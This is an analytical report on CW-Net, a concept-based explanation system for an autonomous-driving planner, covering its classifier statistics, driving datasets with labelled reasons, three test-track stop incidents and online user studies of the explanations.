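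The row for pedestrians has an accuracy of 0.44, a precision of 0.03 and a recall of 0.84. Together, these figures imply that about 205 of every 10,000 scenes contain a pedestrian. If r scenes contain one, the classifier catches 0.84r of them and misses 0.16r. Only 3% of its alarms are right, so it must raise 0.84r / 0.03 = 28r alarms, of which about 27.2r are false. An accuracy of 0.44 means 5,600 errors in total, so 27.3r = 5,600, and r is about 205.

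| Per 10,000 scenes | Classifier reports a pedestrian | Classifier reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present (about 205) | 172 | 33 |
| No pedestrian (about 9,795) | about 5,600 | about 4,200 |

These counts come from rounded figures. A precision reported as 0.03 could be anywhere between 0.025 and 0.035, so the number of real cases could be between about 170 and 240. The number of false alarms stays close to 5,600 across that range.

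The classifier predicts a pedestrian in 84% of the scenes that have one and in about 57% of those that don't. A positive prediction raises the chance that a pedestrian is there from about 2% to 3%, and a negative one lowers it to just under 1%. The score carries some information, but far too little for a driver to act on. Accuracy is a poor guide because a classifier that never predicted a pedestrian would reach 0.98.

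According to MIT News, CW-Net can identify concepts accurately in many settings because its training set is large. The preprint's figures do not support this claim for the earlier version. The *Nature* version may be better, but it still makes errors.

### The planner, the labels or the classifier

Kenny and colleagues reply that poor separation is informative, because if the classifier can't tell scenes with pedestrians from scenes without them, the planner failed to learn the difference. The classifier's only input is the planner's embedding, and if the embedding contains nothing about pedestrians, no classifier can recover them from it. But a classifier can also fail when the information is there, so poor separation doesn't prove that the planner failed to learn the difference.

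The reply fits "bike" best. According to The Rundown, the experimental planner in the *Nature* study was not configured to receive cyclist inputs, even though the perception system detected the cyclist. If the planner in the first preprint had the same configuration, we would expect an F1 of 0.00, and the score would reflect missing data rather than a failure to learn. The result would still have helped an engineer find a real gap.

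The labels could also cause the failure for pedestrians. If the label counts everyone nearby, it includes people on the pavement who don't affect any candidate path. A planner can reasonably discard them, and its embedding would then fail the test even if nothing is wrong with its driving. A label made with hindsight may also mark a pedestrian whom the perception system had not yet detected.

The classifier may also be at fault. It was trained on the choice loss as well as the labels, and pedestrians are rare. Rare labels are often handled by showing the classifier positive and negative examples equally often. Evidence that favours a pedestrian by 1.5 to 1 then produces a score of 0.6, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. At the real frequency of 2%, the probability of a pedestrian given the same evidence is only about 3%. Such rebalancing would produce high recall and low precision,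 as in the pedestrian row. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms but miss more pedestrians, and a single pair of precision and recall values does not show how many of each.

Further experiments could distinguish between these causes. Researchers could train a larger classifier on the same frozen embeddings, and if it found the pedestrians, the original classifier was too weak. They could also train a classifier directly on the planner's input. If that one found the pedestrians but the larger one trained on the embeddings didn't, that would be good evidence that the planner had discarded the information. If both failed, the labels or the perception system would be more likely causes, and people could check a sample of labelled scenes by hand. The sample would need extra scenes labelled "pedestrian", because 300 scenes picked at random would include only about six with that label.

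Even if the planner turned out to be at fault, this would help engineers more than drivers. Engineers could treat the badly separated concepts as a list of things the planner may be ignoring, but drivers would mostly see false alarms.

### Datasets that label a reason

nuPlan's tags describe the scene and the car's motion, and leave open why the driver acted. Other public datasets include reasons. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, introduced BDD-X, which has written explanations for dashcam videos of human driving. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes it as a benchmark that numerous studies have adopted. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built BDD-OIA, which replaces free text with a fixed list of reasons. *ROAD* (2021) introduces a dataset of the same name that labels events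 on video from Oxford, without giving reasons.

| Dataset | Who or what made the labels | What a label contains | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Software | One of 73 scenario types | The scene and the car's motion |
| BDD-X | Crowd workers | A sentence on what the driver did and why | The action and an onlooker's guess at the reason |
| BDD-OIA | Crowd workers | Any of 4 actions and 21 reasons | Which actions are possible, and what allows or prevents them |
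| ROAD | Annotators drawing boxes on video | A road user, its action and its location | The scene |

BDD-X contains 6,984 videos totalling more than 77 hours. Kim and colleagues recruited workers who knew US driving rules and had passed a test, and asked them to comment as a driving instructor would. The workers typed the action (the car moves left) and the justification (a school bus ahead has stopped) into separate boxes. They never spoke to the drivers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the justifications are "post-hoc rationalizations", but expect the justifications to reflect typical causes of human driving.

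Kim and colleagues measured agreement by having two workers annotate each of 998 videos. In 72% of the videos, the workers' counts of separate actions differed by less than three, which is a loose standard when a video contains only three or four. The justifications were compared using CIDEr, a score for overlap in wording that gives more weight to unusual phrases. When both workers had described the action in identical words, their justifications scored 200.7 against each other, compared with 136.7 for a justification taken from a different video with the same action. Knowing only the action, such as that the car slowed down, could therefore account for about two thirds of the measured agreement. The rest presumably came from what the workers saw in the video.

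Labels like these can teach a model to give plausible reasons, but they can't test whether those reasons are faithful. Kim and colleagues trained one explanation generator to attend to the same parts of the video as the driving network, and another without that constraint. On 250 stretches of video, human judges accepted 66.0% of the constrained generator's explanations and 64.0% of the unconstrained generator's. A stricter form of the constraint scored 62.4%. The judges compared the explanations with the road and couldn't see what the driving network had used.

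*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) presents the SAX dataset, which gets closer to the driver's own reasons because drivers in the UK commented aloud as they drove. Annotators combined this commentary with their own judgement to decide which road users had influenced the car. The dataset has only 491 sequences and a vocabulary of 34 words, compared with 1,668 words for justifications in BDD-X.

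For BDD-OIA, workers watched 22,924 five-second clips and marked every possible action, whereas earlier datasets recorded only the action the driver chose. For turns and lane changes, the listed reasons include obstacles and solid lines that rule the action out. These labels are useful for a planner that compares candidates because they also cover options the driver did not take.

Its labels also distinguish people who affect the car's action from people who are merely present. Xu and colleagues selected clips with at least five pedestrians or riders, but by their count the workers named a person or rider as the obstacle at most 5,418 times. Most of the people in these scenes were therefore not a reason for the car to stop. A concept classifier trained on "pedestrian present" would learn something different from one trained on "pedestrian requires a stop", even if both were displayed as "pedestrian".

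*Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) describes how ROAD's annotators draw a box around each active road user, link the boxes over time, and label what the road user is doing and where it is relative to the self-driving car, without guessing at reasons. A typical event might be a pedestrian crossing at a junction. In *A Concept-Based Explainable AI Approach to Action Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Iorio (2025) built a concept bottleneck that uses these events as its concepts and predicts the car's action from them. The model learns which events tend to accompany braking, but a person reading its explanation still has to decide whether the event was a good reason to brake.

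### Labels drafted by language models

By 2025, researchers were using models that process both images and text to write descriptions that crowd workers would once have written. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe objects in BDD-OIA scenes. The system then selected the description that contributed most to predicting the action. In one example, it selected a pedestrian crossing in front of the car as the reason to stop, rather than a false description of a parked car. Because it selects descriptions by how much they help predict the action, it could still select a false one that happens to coincide with braking.

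Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the approach on a much larger scale in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes 20,000 clips of unusual driving situations, each 20 seconds long. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first rated recorded clips for difficulty from 1 to 10, using the front camera. Human experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid. This figure measures the precision of the search and doesn't show how many unusual scenes Gemini rated too low to pass on.

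Gemini then drafted a reason for the car's decision and labelled alternative actions safe, suboptimal or unsafe. One expert checked each draft and another audited the result. Before any corrections, people agreed with 84.69% of the decision labels and 76.11% of the labels for alternatives. Reviewers who start from a fluent draft may accept things they would not have written, so labels written independently might match Gemini's less often.

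The labels for alternatives come closest to what a justification needs, because they cover actions the car rejected. The experts corrected these labels more often than any others. Huang and colleagues describe them as risk assessments, since nobody observed what would have happened if the car had taken the other action.

The decision labels have a different limitation, which is that Gemini was given the path the car went on to take before it wrote the reason. When the car stopped, Gemini had to pick something in the scene that would explain a stop. Huang and colleagues caution that the labels do not recover the driver's intention. Motional's announcement (2026) is less careful, saying that the annotations let researchers understand "why specific actions were taken". In its example, a car stopped at night near roadworks, apparently confused, but a small animal was crossing ahead. The animal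 may well be the right explanation, but the same method applied to CW-Net's unexplained stops could easily have given the traffic cone as the reason, as the human driver did.

For training a concept classifier, such labels would be most useful as descriptions of the scene and the car's options. If a planner also learned from the drafted reasons, its explanations would tend to resemble Gemini's account of good driving, whether or not its choices depended on those reasons.

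### Rare scenes

The scenes where an explanation matters most usually have the fewest examples. In BDD-OIA, "traffic light is green" occurs 7,805 times and "no lane on the left" 150 times. Finer labels make this shortage worse. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a successor to ROAD, has 12 types of road user, 30 actions and 16 locations, which allow 5,760 combinations in principle, many of which will be rare or impossible.

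Repeating the rare examples during training is a simple remedy. Iorio tried this at three rates for the less common car actions, using an ordinary image network as a comparison for the concept bottleneck. Repetition gives those cases more weight in training but adds no new ones. If all the examples of a cyclist turning left come from one sunny junction, the network may learn to recognise the junction instead of the turn.

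Car companies can search for more examples instead. *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage search system at General Motors. One model first converts every detected object into a numerical summary, for less than a dollar per million objects. A text query then retrieves the objects whose summaries match it best, and only those go to a more expensive model that reasons about the whole scene. To find an unfamiliar kind of scene, engineers adjust the query side of the system with fewer than 100 labelled examples and leave the stored summaries unchanged.

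A hundred examples may be enough to guide a search, but not to measure how much it missed. If the first stage fails to detect an ambulance, that ambulance never reaches the model that could have recognised it. To estimate recall, someone would have to check a random sample of the archived scenes that the search did not return, and for very rare scenes that sample would have to be large.

Searching for difficult scenes also makes them more common in the data. A classifier trained mainly on nuReasoning would be trained on far more roadworks and stray animals than a car encounters in ordinary traffic. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the classifier would probably give such scenes scores that are too high on the road, and they would have to test its precision on ordinary driving.

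### What outsiders can and cannot repeat

nuPlan's scenario tags and simulator are public, so another team could build its own concept layer and test it on the same recordings. The release includes camera and laser data for only 128 of the 1,282 hours. For the rest, researchers have to rely on the object tracks that Motional's software produced, and can't go back to the images to see whether a tagged pedestrian was really there. Motional offers its datasets free for academic use under non-commercial terms. In nuReasoning, 1,000 clips stay private as a test set.

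Neither dataset includes the trained planner that CW-Net was built on. nuPlan's example planners are two simple rule-based ones and two neural networks that output a path directly, without ranking candidates. A new study could show whether "pedestrian" is learnable from another planner's embeddings, but not why the classifier in the first preprint raised so many false alarms, because that depends on what Motional's planner had stored about each scene. Checking this independently would require that planner, or at least its embeddings for a set of labelled scenes, along with the exact rule behind each label.

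## Three unexpected stops on a test track

Many of CW-Net's concept alarms were false on recorded scenes, but its display proved useful when Kenny and colleagues tested it in a real Motional car. The first preprint describes three incidents in which the car stopped for reasons that its safety driver misjudged, and it is the source for the details below unless another is named. Each time, the display suggested a different reason from the driver's, and the researchers looked for evidence to decide between them. The preprint also briefly mentions a fourth incident, in which the displayed concept turned out not to be the cause.

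### The car, the crew and the display

The tests took place on a closed course or private lot, with three people in the car. An experienced safety driver drove manually between tests, switched on self-driving mode at the start of each one, and took over if the car drove unsafely. A support engineer ran CW-Net and set the destinations, and a researcher directed the testing. Tomov writes that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person drove the car for the public-road recordings used in one of the online studies.

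A screen showed a map with the objects the perception system had detected, the planned path in green, and the concept scores as percentages. These percentages can't be read as the chance that something is there, since only 10% of the alarms for "close to another vehicle" were right on held-out recordings. The Rundown, citing the project's website, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

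The planner did not control the car directly. Its path first went through a wrapper, software that Motional built so that it could test experimental planners on real cars. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Lab2Car*, explain how it works. The wrapper treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and surrounds it with limits. Some limits keep the car within the drivable space to its left and right. Others restrict its progress p along the path at each future time t:

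p_lower(t) < p(t) < p_upper(t)

An optimiser then finds a smooth path that respects the limits and stays close to the sketch. If the wrapper predicts that a vehicle will be stationary 12 metres ahead for the next few seconds, the upper limit stays below 12 metres and the optimiser has to brake, even if the planner chose a steady 30 km/h. The wrapper can therefore stop the car for a reason that plays no part in the planner's choice.

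The concepts available to the display also varied, because each test used one of the two label sets.

| Label set | Concepts | Incidents it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 labels | Left, right, straight, stopped, slow, approaching stopped vehicle, intersection, close to another vehicle | Pickup zone, traffic cone |
| 10 labels | Slow, stopped, fast, stop sign, traffic light, intersection, pedestrian, following, close to cyclist, pickup or drop-off zone | Cyclist |

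The three incidents therefore involved at least two separately trained models.

### Parked vehicles near a pickup zone

The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pickup and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause. The display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and vehicles were parked nearby.

To test this, the driver manually moved the car farther from the parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car began to move. Kenny and colleagues also compared the score with the car's speed across their tests. A cutoff fitted to that data accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this incident.

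Even if the driver's theory had been correct, the display could not have supported it. "Close to another vehicle" appears only in the 8-label set, which has no concept for a pickup zone. The 10-label set has the pickup zone but not the nearby vehicle, so neither model could score both explanations. A high score for "close to another vehicle" is weak evidence when the model has no score for the alternative. It is weaker still because the car had a strong bias towards predicting this concept, as Kenny and colleagues note, and their plot of the concept's scores at two test sites starts at about 50%.

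The evidence against the driver's theory therefore comes from moving the car. If the zone alone had been stopping it, a short move away from the parked vehicles should have made no difference, provided the car stayed about as close to the zone. But the driver took over, moved the car and restarted self-driving, and any of these steps might have freed a stuck planner. Heim and colleagues saw a different learned planner get stuck on a private track, where it repeatedly output stationary paths after coming to a stop. A useful control would have been to drive the car away, return it to the original spot and switch self-driving on again. If it stayed stuck there but moved once someone had driven the parked vehicles away, that would be strong evidence that the vehicles had been stopping it.

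Even that result would not show that the planner caused the stop. The car was running the parallel variant, in which the concept scores don't affect the choice of path, so the score could match the cause of the stop without being part of it. The wrapper could also have stopped the car, because it limits forward progress when other road users are close enough to the path. Parked vehicles could therefore have held the car back even though the planner's path moved forward. Comparing the planner's path with the wrapper's final path would settle this, since a stationary planner path would mean that the stop came from the planner.

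### The traffic cone

At another location, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone. On the display, "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was in front of it.

The researchers removed the cone and ran the test again. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept score rose and fell similarly. To compare the two runs, they stretched the recordings in time until they lined up and measured the distance between the curves, where zero means identical. The distance was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average above 200 for randomly chosen events. That benchmark is lenient, because two approaches to a stop at the same spot would be more alike than two random events, whatever the cause. But the conclusion about the cone doesn't depend on this comparison, because the car stopped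 without the cone.

As with the pickup zone, the display could not have confirmed the driver's explanation, because neither label set includes a cone. If the planner had stopped for the cone, "approaching stopped vehicle" might well have been the closest available label, since a cone in the lane and a stationary van both call for braking. Only the repeat run distinguished between the two explanations.

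Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner stopped because it had matched the scene to training examples of approaching a stopped vehicle. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a vehicle. Two further observations support this explanation. The score peaked before the car stopped, so it was not simply a reaction to standing still, and across the tests the car tended to lose speed when the score rose above 50%. But any other fault tied to that location would also have made the car stop again without the cone.

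This worry proved real in the fourth incident, another case of unexplained braking while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active. Kenny and colleagues had already included it in their online study when they found that the braking came from a failure in the trajectory generator, which supplies the candidate paths, and not from the concept. They left the incident out of their results, although they say that the explanation eventually led them to the fault. They also attribute this concept's higher scores on their large track to problems with the generator.

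The design of CW-Net suggests how this could happen. If the generator supplies only paths that brake, the scorer has to pick one of them. CW-Net calculates its concept scores from the path as well as the scene, and a braking path may look like an approach to a stopped vehicle even on an empty road. The braking would then cause the high score. The display would still show the numbers the scorer used, but changing them could not have kept the car moving.

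An engineer could use the planner's records to test whether this also happened at the cone. The first step would be to check whether the candidates included a path that continued past the spot. If one did, the engineer could lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" scores and recompute the ranking to see whether the car would have driven on. Removing the cone had tested only the driver's theory, not the effect of the concept itself.

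### The cyclist

The researchers also tested whether the car would stop safely for a cyclist who crossed its path, swayed or stood still. The driver switched on self-driving while approaching the cyclist, at any speed that felt safe, and that speed determined how fast the car then travelled.

The car stopped every time. MIT News reports that the driver assumed it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout the tests. The driver gradually noticed this and became more careful. In the early runs, the car approached at speed from far back, but later the driver switched on self-driving from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

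In this case the researchers analysed the system afterwards instead of changing the scene. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists, so it ignored them. It chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and built-in, rule-based systems overrode it and stopped the car. MIT News describes this as an emergency braking procedure that started when the car got too close.

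The driver's assumption was partly right. The car had detected the cyclist and stopped, but its planner had contributed nothing. The cyclist's safety depended on the backup system and the driver, so extra caution was reasonable even though the backup had worked every time.

The low score was much weaker evidence than this outcome suggests. On held-out recordings, the concept classifier missed 58% of cyclists and raised a false alarm in nearly four out of five scenes without one, so a low score was more common when a cyclist was present than when there was none. The preprint also considers whether the training data contained too few cyclists or the training method handled rare labels badly. The planner could have responded to cyclists perfectly well and still received the 1% score if the classifier failed to detect that response. The display gave people a reason to carry out the later analysis,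 which showed what was wrong.

A run without the cyclist would have made the display more informative. An equally low score with nobody there would have shown that the score did not respond to this cyclist. A clear rise when the cyclist appeared, even from 0.1% to 0.8%, would have meant that some information about the cyclist was reaching the planner.

A safety driver who is too careful because of a misleadingly low score loses a little time, but one who relaxes because of a misleadingly high score may brake too late. A low "close to cyclist" score beside a visible cyclist is therefore worth acting on even when the concept is unreliable, but a high score should not reassure the driver.

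The green path on the screen, which the preprint labels with the symbol for the planner's output, may have been a more direct clue. If it showed the planned path before any override, it would have run into the cyclist on the map while the car was braking. A driver could have noticed that conflict without knowing anything about concepts.

It is also hard to tell how much the display changed the driver's behaviour. The driver saw the low score during the same runs in which the car made its late, rule-based stops. A person who has felt several such stops might start more slowly next time even without looking at a screen. Separating these influences would have required other drivers to do the same runs with the scores hidden.

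### When another module does the braking

In the cyclist tests, the car's motion differed from the planner's choice, and Heim and colleagues measured how large such a difference can be. They ran a learned planner called Urban Driver with different wrapper settings in simulations based on 1,602 recorded driving scenarios. When the wrapper followed the planner's path and ignored obstacles, the car had 0.057 front collisions per scenario and travelled 215 metres on average. With limits for obstacles, collisions fell to 0.008 and the distance to 136 metres. Because the planner was the same in both cases, an explanation of its choices would have missed much of the reason the car travelled over a third less far.

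Heim and colleagues saw the same effect on a private track. With a setting that ignored moving obstacles, Urban Driver twice failed to stop for the vehicle ahead, and the safety driver had to take over. With a stricter setting, the car stopped safely. They say that the wrapper can mask unsafe planning, and they recommend that engineers check for this by comparing the planner's sketch with the final path or by replaying the scene in simulation with different settings. In the cyclist tests, the comparison would have shown a sketch that went through the cyclist and a final path that stopped short.

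Kenny and colleagues do not specify whether this wrapper or another module braked for the cyclist. The answer would affect how much extra caution the driver needed. The wrapper plans several seconds ahead, so it can start slowing the car early. An emergency brake that acts only when the car is already close to the cyclist is less able to compensate for a wet road or a delayed detection.

Other driving systems have similar safety layers. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare a planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and hand control to a fallback controller if the path is dangerous. For driving models that write out their reasoning, it also proposes checking whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre described in the text. This kind of check would probably not have caught the cyclist problem, because the planner's concept scores and path were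 consistent in leaving the cyclist out. The conflict was between the planner's path and the car's motion.

A display could report that conflict with a message such as "planner: continue; backup system: braking for cyclist". The backup would have to supply its own reason, which could also be wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) studies a safety layer that can brake over a learned driving system in simulation, and counts its interventions by severity. The layer sometimes reacted to faulty obstacle detections. With lane information from the learned system, it recognised that some of these obstacles were outside the car's lane, and it more often released the throttle instead of braking hard. An unexplained stop can therefore result from a false object in the backup as well as from a mistake in the planner.

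The boundary between the modules becomes less clear when the safety layer warns the planner. *Synergistic Simplex* tested this on nuPlan by passing the layer's limits to the planner, which could then change its path before an emergency stop became necessary. The system completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). The planner in such a system still chooses the path, but within a limit set by the safety layer. A list of concepts such as "close to cyclist" would omit that limit unless the display showed it separately.

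### How far the incidents generalise

Kenny and colleagues selected the three incidents because the explanations had helped. Without a count of all the unexpected stops, including those where the display was misleading or irrelevant, readers cannot tell how often a safety driver would benefit. At least one case, the omitted generator failure, was less straightforward. The researchers also knew which explanation they were testing when they judged the results.

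The car was likely to behave unexpectedly because its planner was experimental, and Tomov writes that CW-Net could help explain the planner's gaps. This planner suited a demonstration because one that rarely makes mistakes offers few chances to diagnose them. On a more mature planner, unexpected stops would be rarer and might have subtler causes than a missing input for cyclists. According to The Rundown, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios and on one type of planner.

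The incidents support the use of these explanations by engineers better than their use in an emergency. Eoin Kenny tells MIT News that real-time data lets people test the system during deployment, which describes the pickup-zone and cone incidents well. The crew had a stationary car, time to discuss the scores and permission to rearrange the scene. MIT News also suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem could slow down or take over sooner. The driver in the tests did start more slowly, but only after several runs with the same cyclist on a closed site, and a driver on a public road may have only one encounter.

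Kenny and colleagues interviewed four safety drivers and one engineer after the tests, but used the interviews only to write survey questions whose results they do not report. To check more widely, they replayed the incidents to people online. In a direct test on the track, several drivers would predict in writing, before each run, where the car would stop and why, with the concept scores visible in half the runs and hidden in the rest.

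## Online studies of CW-Net's explanations

Only a small test crew saw CW-Net's display during the track tests, so the researchers used online studies to test whether it would also change other people's understanding. In the study in the first preprint, participants judged the driver's theories about the three unexpected stops. In later studies, made public in 2026, participants predicted what a car would do next, which is closer to what a safety driver needs to do.

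### Agreement with the driver's mistaken belief

Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 people online and showed them videos that re-created the stops at the pickup zone, the traffic cone and the cyclist. Throughout, one group received CW-Net's concept information for each stop, while a control group was told only that the car had been trained on human demonstrations. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's first idea of why the car had made each stop. The researchers treated all three ideas as mistaken, so they counted a lower rating as a better understanding of the car.

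The mean rating was 3.37 in the explanation group and 5.46 in the control group, with standard deviations (a measure of spread around the mean) of 1.63 and 0.89. If the explanations had made no difference, a gap this large would have arisen by chance less than once in a thousand studies. The explanation group agreed less with the driver in each of the three incidents, which Kenny and colleagues plot separately. Their main text reports one effect size for all three, a Cohen's d of 1.58.

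Cohen's d is the gap between two means divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (M_control − M_explanation) / s, where s = √[(s_control² + s_explanation²) / 2]

The reported values give s = √[(0.89² + 1.63²) / 2] = 1.31 and an effect size of 2.09 / 1.31 = 1.59, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Effects above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person in the explanation group would have given a lower rating than a random person in the control group about 87% of the time. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error would put the effect between roughly 1.2 and 2.0, which is large even at the low end.

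Ratings were spread almost twice as widely in the explanation group as in the control group. Most people in the control group found the driver's idea fairly convincing, whereas people who saw the concepts disagreed about it. The explanation group's mean was only a little below 4, the middle of the scale, and on the same bell-curve assumption, about a third of its ratings would still have been above 4. A typical participant in that group seems to have come to doubt the driver's idea without firmly rejecting it.

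### Doubting the driver and predicting the car

These ratings are good evidence that concept information can weaken a wrong belief. They are much weaker evidence about prediction, because nobody in this study had to predict anything. Kenny and colleagues write in their summary that the explanations let the human driver better predict the car's behaviour, but the evidence for that claim has to come from the track tests.

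Someone who no longer believes the car stopped for the cone could adopt one of several other beliefs about why it stopped, or none. The table below gives examples, each of which implies something different about what the car would do next.

| Belief about the stop | Same place, cone removed | Same cone on another road |
|---|---|---|
| The cone made the car stop | It drives on | It stops |
| The planner mistook the scene for an approach to a stopped vehicle | It stops | It depends on what else is in the scene |
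| The planner had only braking paths to choose from at this spot | It stops | It probably drives on |
| No idea | No prediction | No prediction |

A person holding any of the last three beliefs would disagree with the driver and could give the same low rating, but only the second belief is the explanation that CW-Net suggested. Asking participants what would happen if the cone were removed would have distinguished people who still blamed the cone from people with a usable alternative explanation. The correct answer was already known from the track test. This question would not have distinguished the second belief from the third. That would require showing participants the car approaching a new place.

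The usefulness of the rating also depends on how accurate the researchers' own account of each stop is. The driver's idea about the cyclist was partly right, since the car did respond to the cyclist even though its planner did not. If a participant saw the low "close to cyclist" score and concluded that the car couldn't see cyclists at all, they would replace a partly correct belief with a false one, but their lower rating would count as an improvement. How serious this is depends on the exact statement participants rated, because "the car stopped because of the cyclist" is largely true, while "the planner chose to stop because of the cyclist" is false.

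The concept scores for the pickup-zone stop came from the parallel variant, so even a participant who fully accepted the display would not necessarily have learned why the car stopped.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that explanations support mental model alignment "across the population". The test supports generalising to other people, since another 120 participants would probably react to the same videos in much the same way. However, it does not show how well explanations work for other stops, because it used only three, which the researchers had selected because the display had been helpful. Even 10,000 participants would only make the average for these three stops more precise. To generalise to other stops, researchers would need a few dozen, sampled from everything that went wrong in testing, and an analysis that allows for differences between incidents as well as between people.

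### What the control group learned

The control explanation was included to balance cognitive load by giving both groups something to read and think about. This rules out the objection that the explanation group did better merely because an extra message made them pay attention. But the two messages differed greatly in content. The statement about human demonstrations applied equally to every stop and offered no alternative to the driver's own idea of the cause, while the concept information pointed to a specific rival cause.

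This makes it hard to tell how much participants understood. When someone reads "approaching stopped vehicle" and is then asked whether the cone was responsible, it is fairly obvious which answer the display suggests. Participants who gave low ratings may have worked out what the planner was doing, or they may have repeated what they had just read.

The control message may also have raised agreement with the driver. People brake for cyclists and often slow down near places where passengers get in and out, so participants could expect a car that learned from people to do the same. If the message made the driver's ideas more plausible, the control group's 5.46 is higher than it would have been with no message, and that increase accounts for part of the 2.09 gap. A third group that saw only the videos would have tested this.

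Giving one group a specific but irrelevant concept, such as "intersection" for the stop at the cone, would have been even more informative. If agreement with the driver had fallen just as far in that group, the effect would have come from receiving any specific rival explanation. The study was not designed with such a group, but in one incident the concept turned out to indicate the wrong cause.

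### The incident left out of the results

The online study originally included the fourth incident, in which the display attributed the braking to a stopped vehicle, but a fault in the trajectory generator had caused it. Kenny and colleagues found the fault only after collecting the responses. Despite the incorrect explanation, the explanation group's answers had shifted significantly compared with the control group's.

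They left the incident out of the results because the concept was not the real cause of the braking. This is defensible, since the study was meant to test whether a correct explanation improves people's beliefs, and the explanation for this incident turned out to be incorrect. They also disclosed the omission.

But the omitted responses affect how to read the others. When the display named the wrong cause, participants still became less inclined to agree with the driver, as they did in the other three incidents, so by the study's measure the wrong explanation had worked. We therefore can't tell from a low rating whether an explanation persuaded people because it was right or because it was specific and looked authoritative. The participants had little chance of noticing the error, since the researchers had believed the same explanation when they designed the study.

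Leaving the incident out also limits the average d of 1.58 to stops where the researchers still accepted the concept-based explanation after investigating. A safety driver watching a live display has to respond without that investigation, whether the explanation is correct or not. A useful average for that driver would include failures in proportion to how often they happen. Researchers can't estimate that proportion from four selected incidents, and it would be wrong to conclude that the display misleads people a quarter of the time.

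Participants were arguably right to doubt the driver if the driver's idea about the fourth stop was also wrong, and replacing one wrong belief with another would then make the rating no worse. But the new belief could still lead people to make worse decisions. An engineer who believed that the planner was falsely detecting a stopped vehicle might retrain the scorer on more examples of empty roads, which would not fix the fault in the generator. A driver with the same belief would be alert near anything resembling a parked car and might relax elsewhere, although a generator fault could make the car brake where there is nothing like a parked car.

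The test crew could recover from the mistake because they had the planner's records and could keep investigating, while the online participants had only a video and a concept. This suggests that the danger of a wrong explanation depends heavily on whether its reader can check it, and that an error that only delays an engineer might lead a driver into an accident.

In this incident, people also inferred more from the display than it reported. The "approaching stopped vehicle" score was high, but the display did not show that the score made the car brake. It was natural to infer this because the researchers presented the score as an explanation of the braking. The display could partly address this by indicating when the generator has offered no path that keeps the car moving, so viewers would know that the scorer could not affect whether the car braked. Researchers could also ask participants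 how sure they are of the new cause, since the agreement rating would look the same whether they were confident or not. A wrong concept does limited damage if people abandon the driver's idea but remain unsure what to replace it with, and more if they become confident in the wrong concept.

### The 2026 prediction studies

The studies reported in 2026 address the main gap in the first study by asking about the car's behaviour. The Rundown describes two of them. One had 39 participants, of whom nine were Motional experts and 30 were non-experts. The other concerned situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. It compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, and analysed 99 participants after excluding people who failed attention checks.

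| | First preprint (2024) | Experts and non-experts (2026) | Situational awareness (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 120 | 9 experts, 30 non-experts | 99 analysed |
| Material | Videos re-creating three track stops | Not given in the public summaries | Recordings from public roads |
| Comparison | Statement that the car learned from human demonstrations | Not given in the public summaries | Speed and steering |
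| Outcome | Agreement with the driver's mistaken idea | Prediction of the car's behaviour | Prediction, including during surprising events |
| Reported effect | d = 1.58 | Improvement, no size given | Improvement, no size given |

MIT News reports that explanations "significantly improved" people's predictions in online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas. Neither MIT News nor The Rundown gives an effect size or the share of predictions that were correct. Tomov, writing for Motional, does not discuss the online studies. "Significantly" here normally means that the difference was larger than chance would easily explain, so the improvement may have been small.

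If the researchers split the 99 people into two nearly equal groups and compared one prediction score per person, an observed effect as small as about d = 0.4 would be significant at the usual 5% level. That is a quarter of the effect in the first study. An even smaller difference could have been significant if every participant used both displays, or if the analysis treated each of many clips separately. The two effects would not be directly comparable in any case, because lowering someone's agreement with a statement is much easier than improving their forecasts of a moving car.

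Nine experts are too few to support firm conclusions on their own. If they were split into groups of five and four, the groups would have had to differ by a d of about 1.6 for the result to be significant, though a far smaller difference would be enough if each expert worked both with and without the concepts. If the researchers averaged all 39 participants, non-experts would account for more than three quarters of the average. The experts' results matter because test crews and engineers are the people most likely to use such a display soon. They may already know which situations Motional's planners handle poorly, in which case the concepts would add little, or they may be better than outsiders at interpreting a score. Separate results for experts and non-experts, with margins of error, would help to tell which.

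Speed and steering are a better comparison than the general statement in the first study because they change from moment to moment and help with prediction. A car already slowing down, for example, will usually keep slowing for another second or two. An improvement over speed and steering therefore can't be explained by a lack of information in the control condition.

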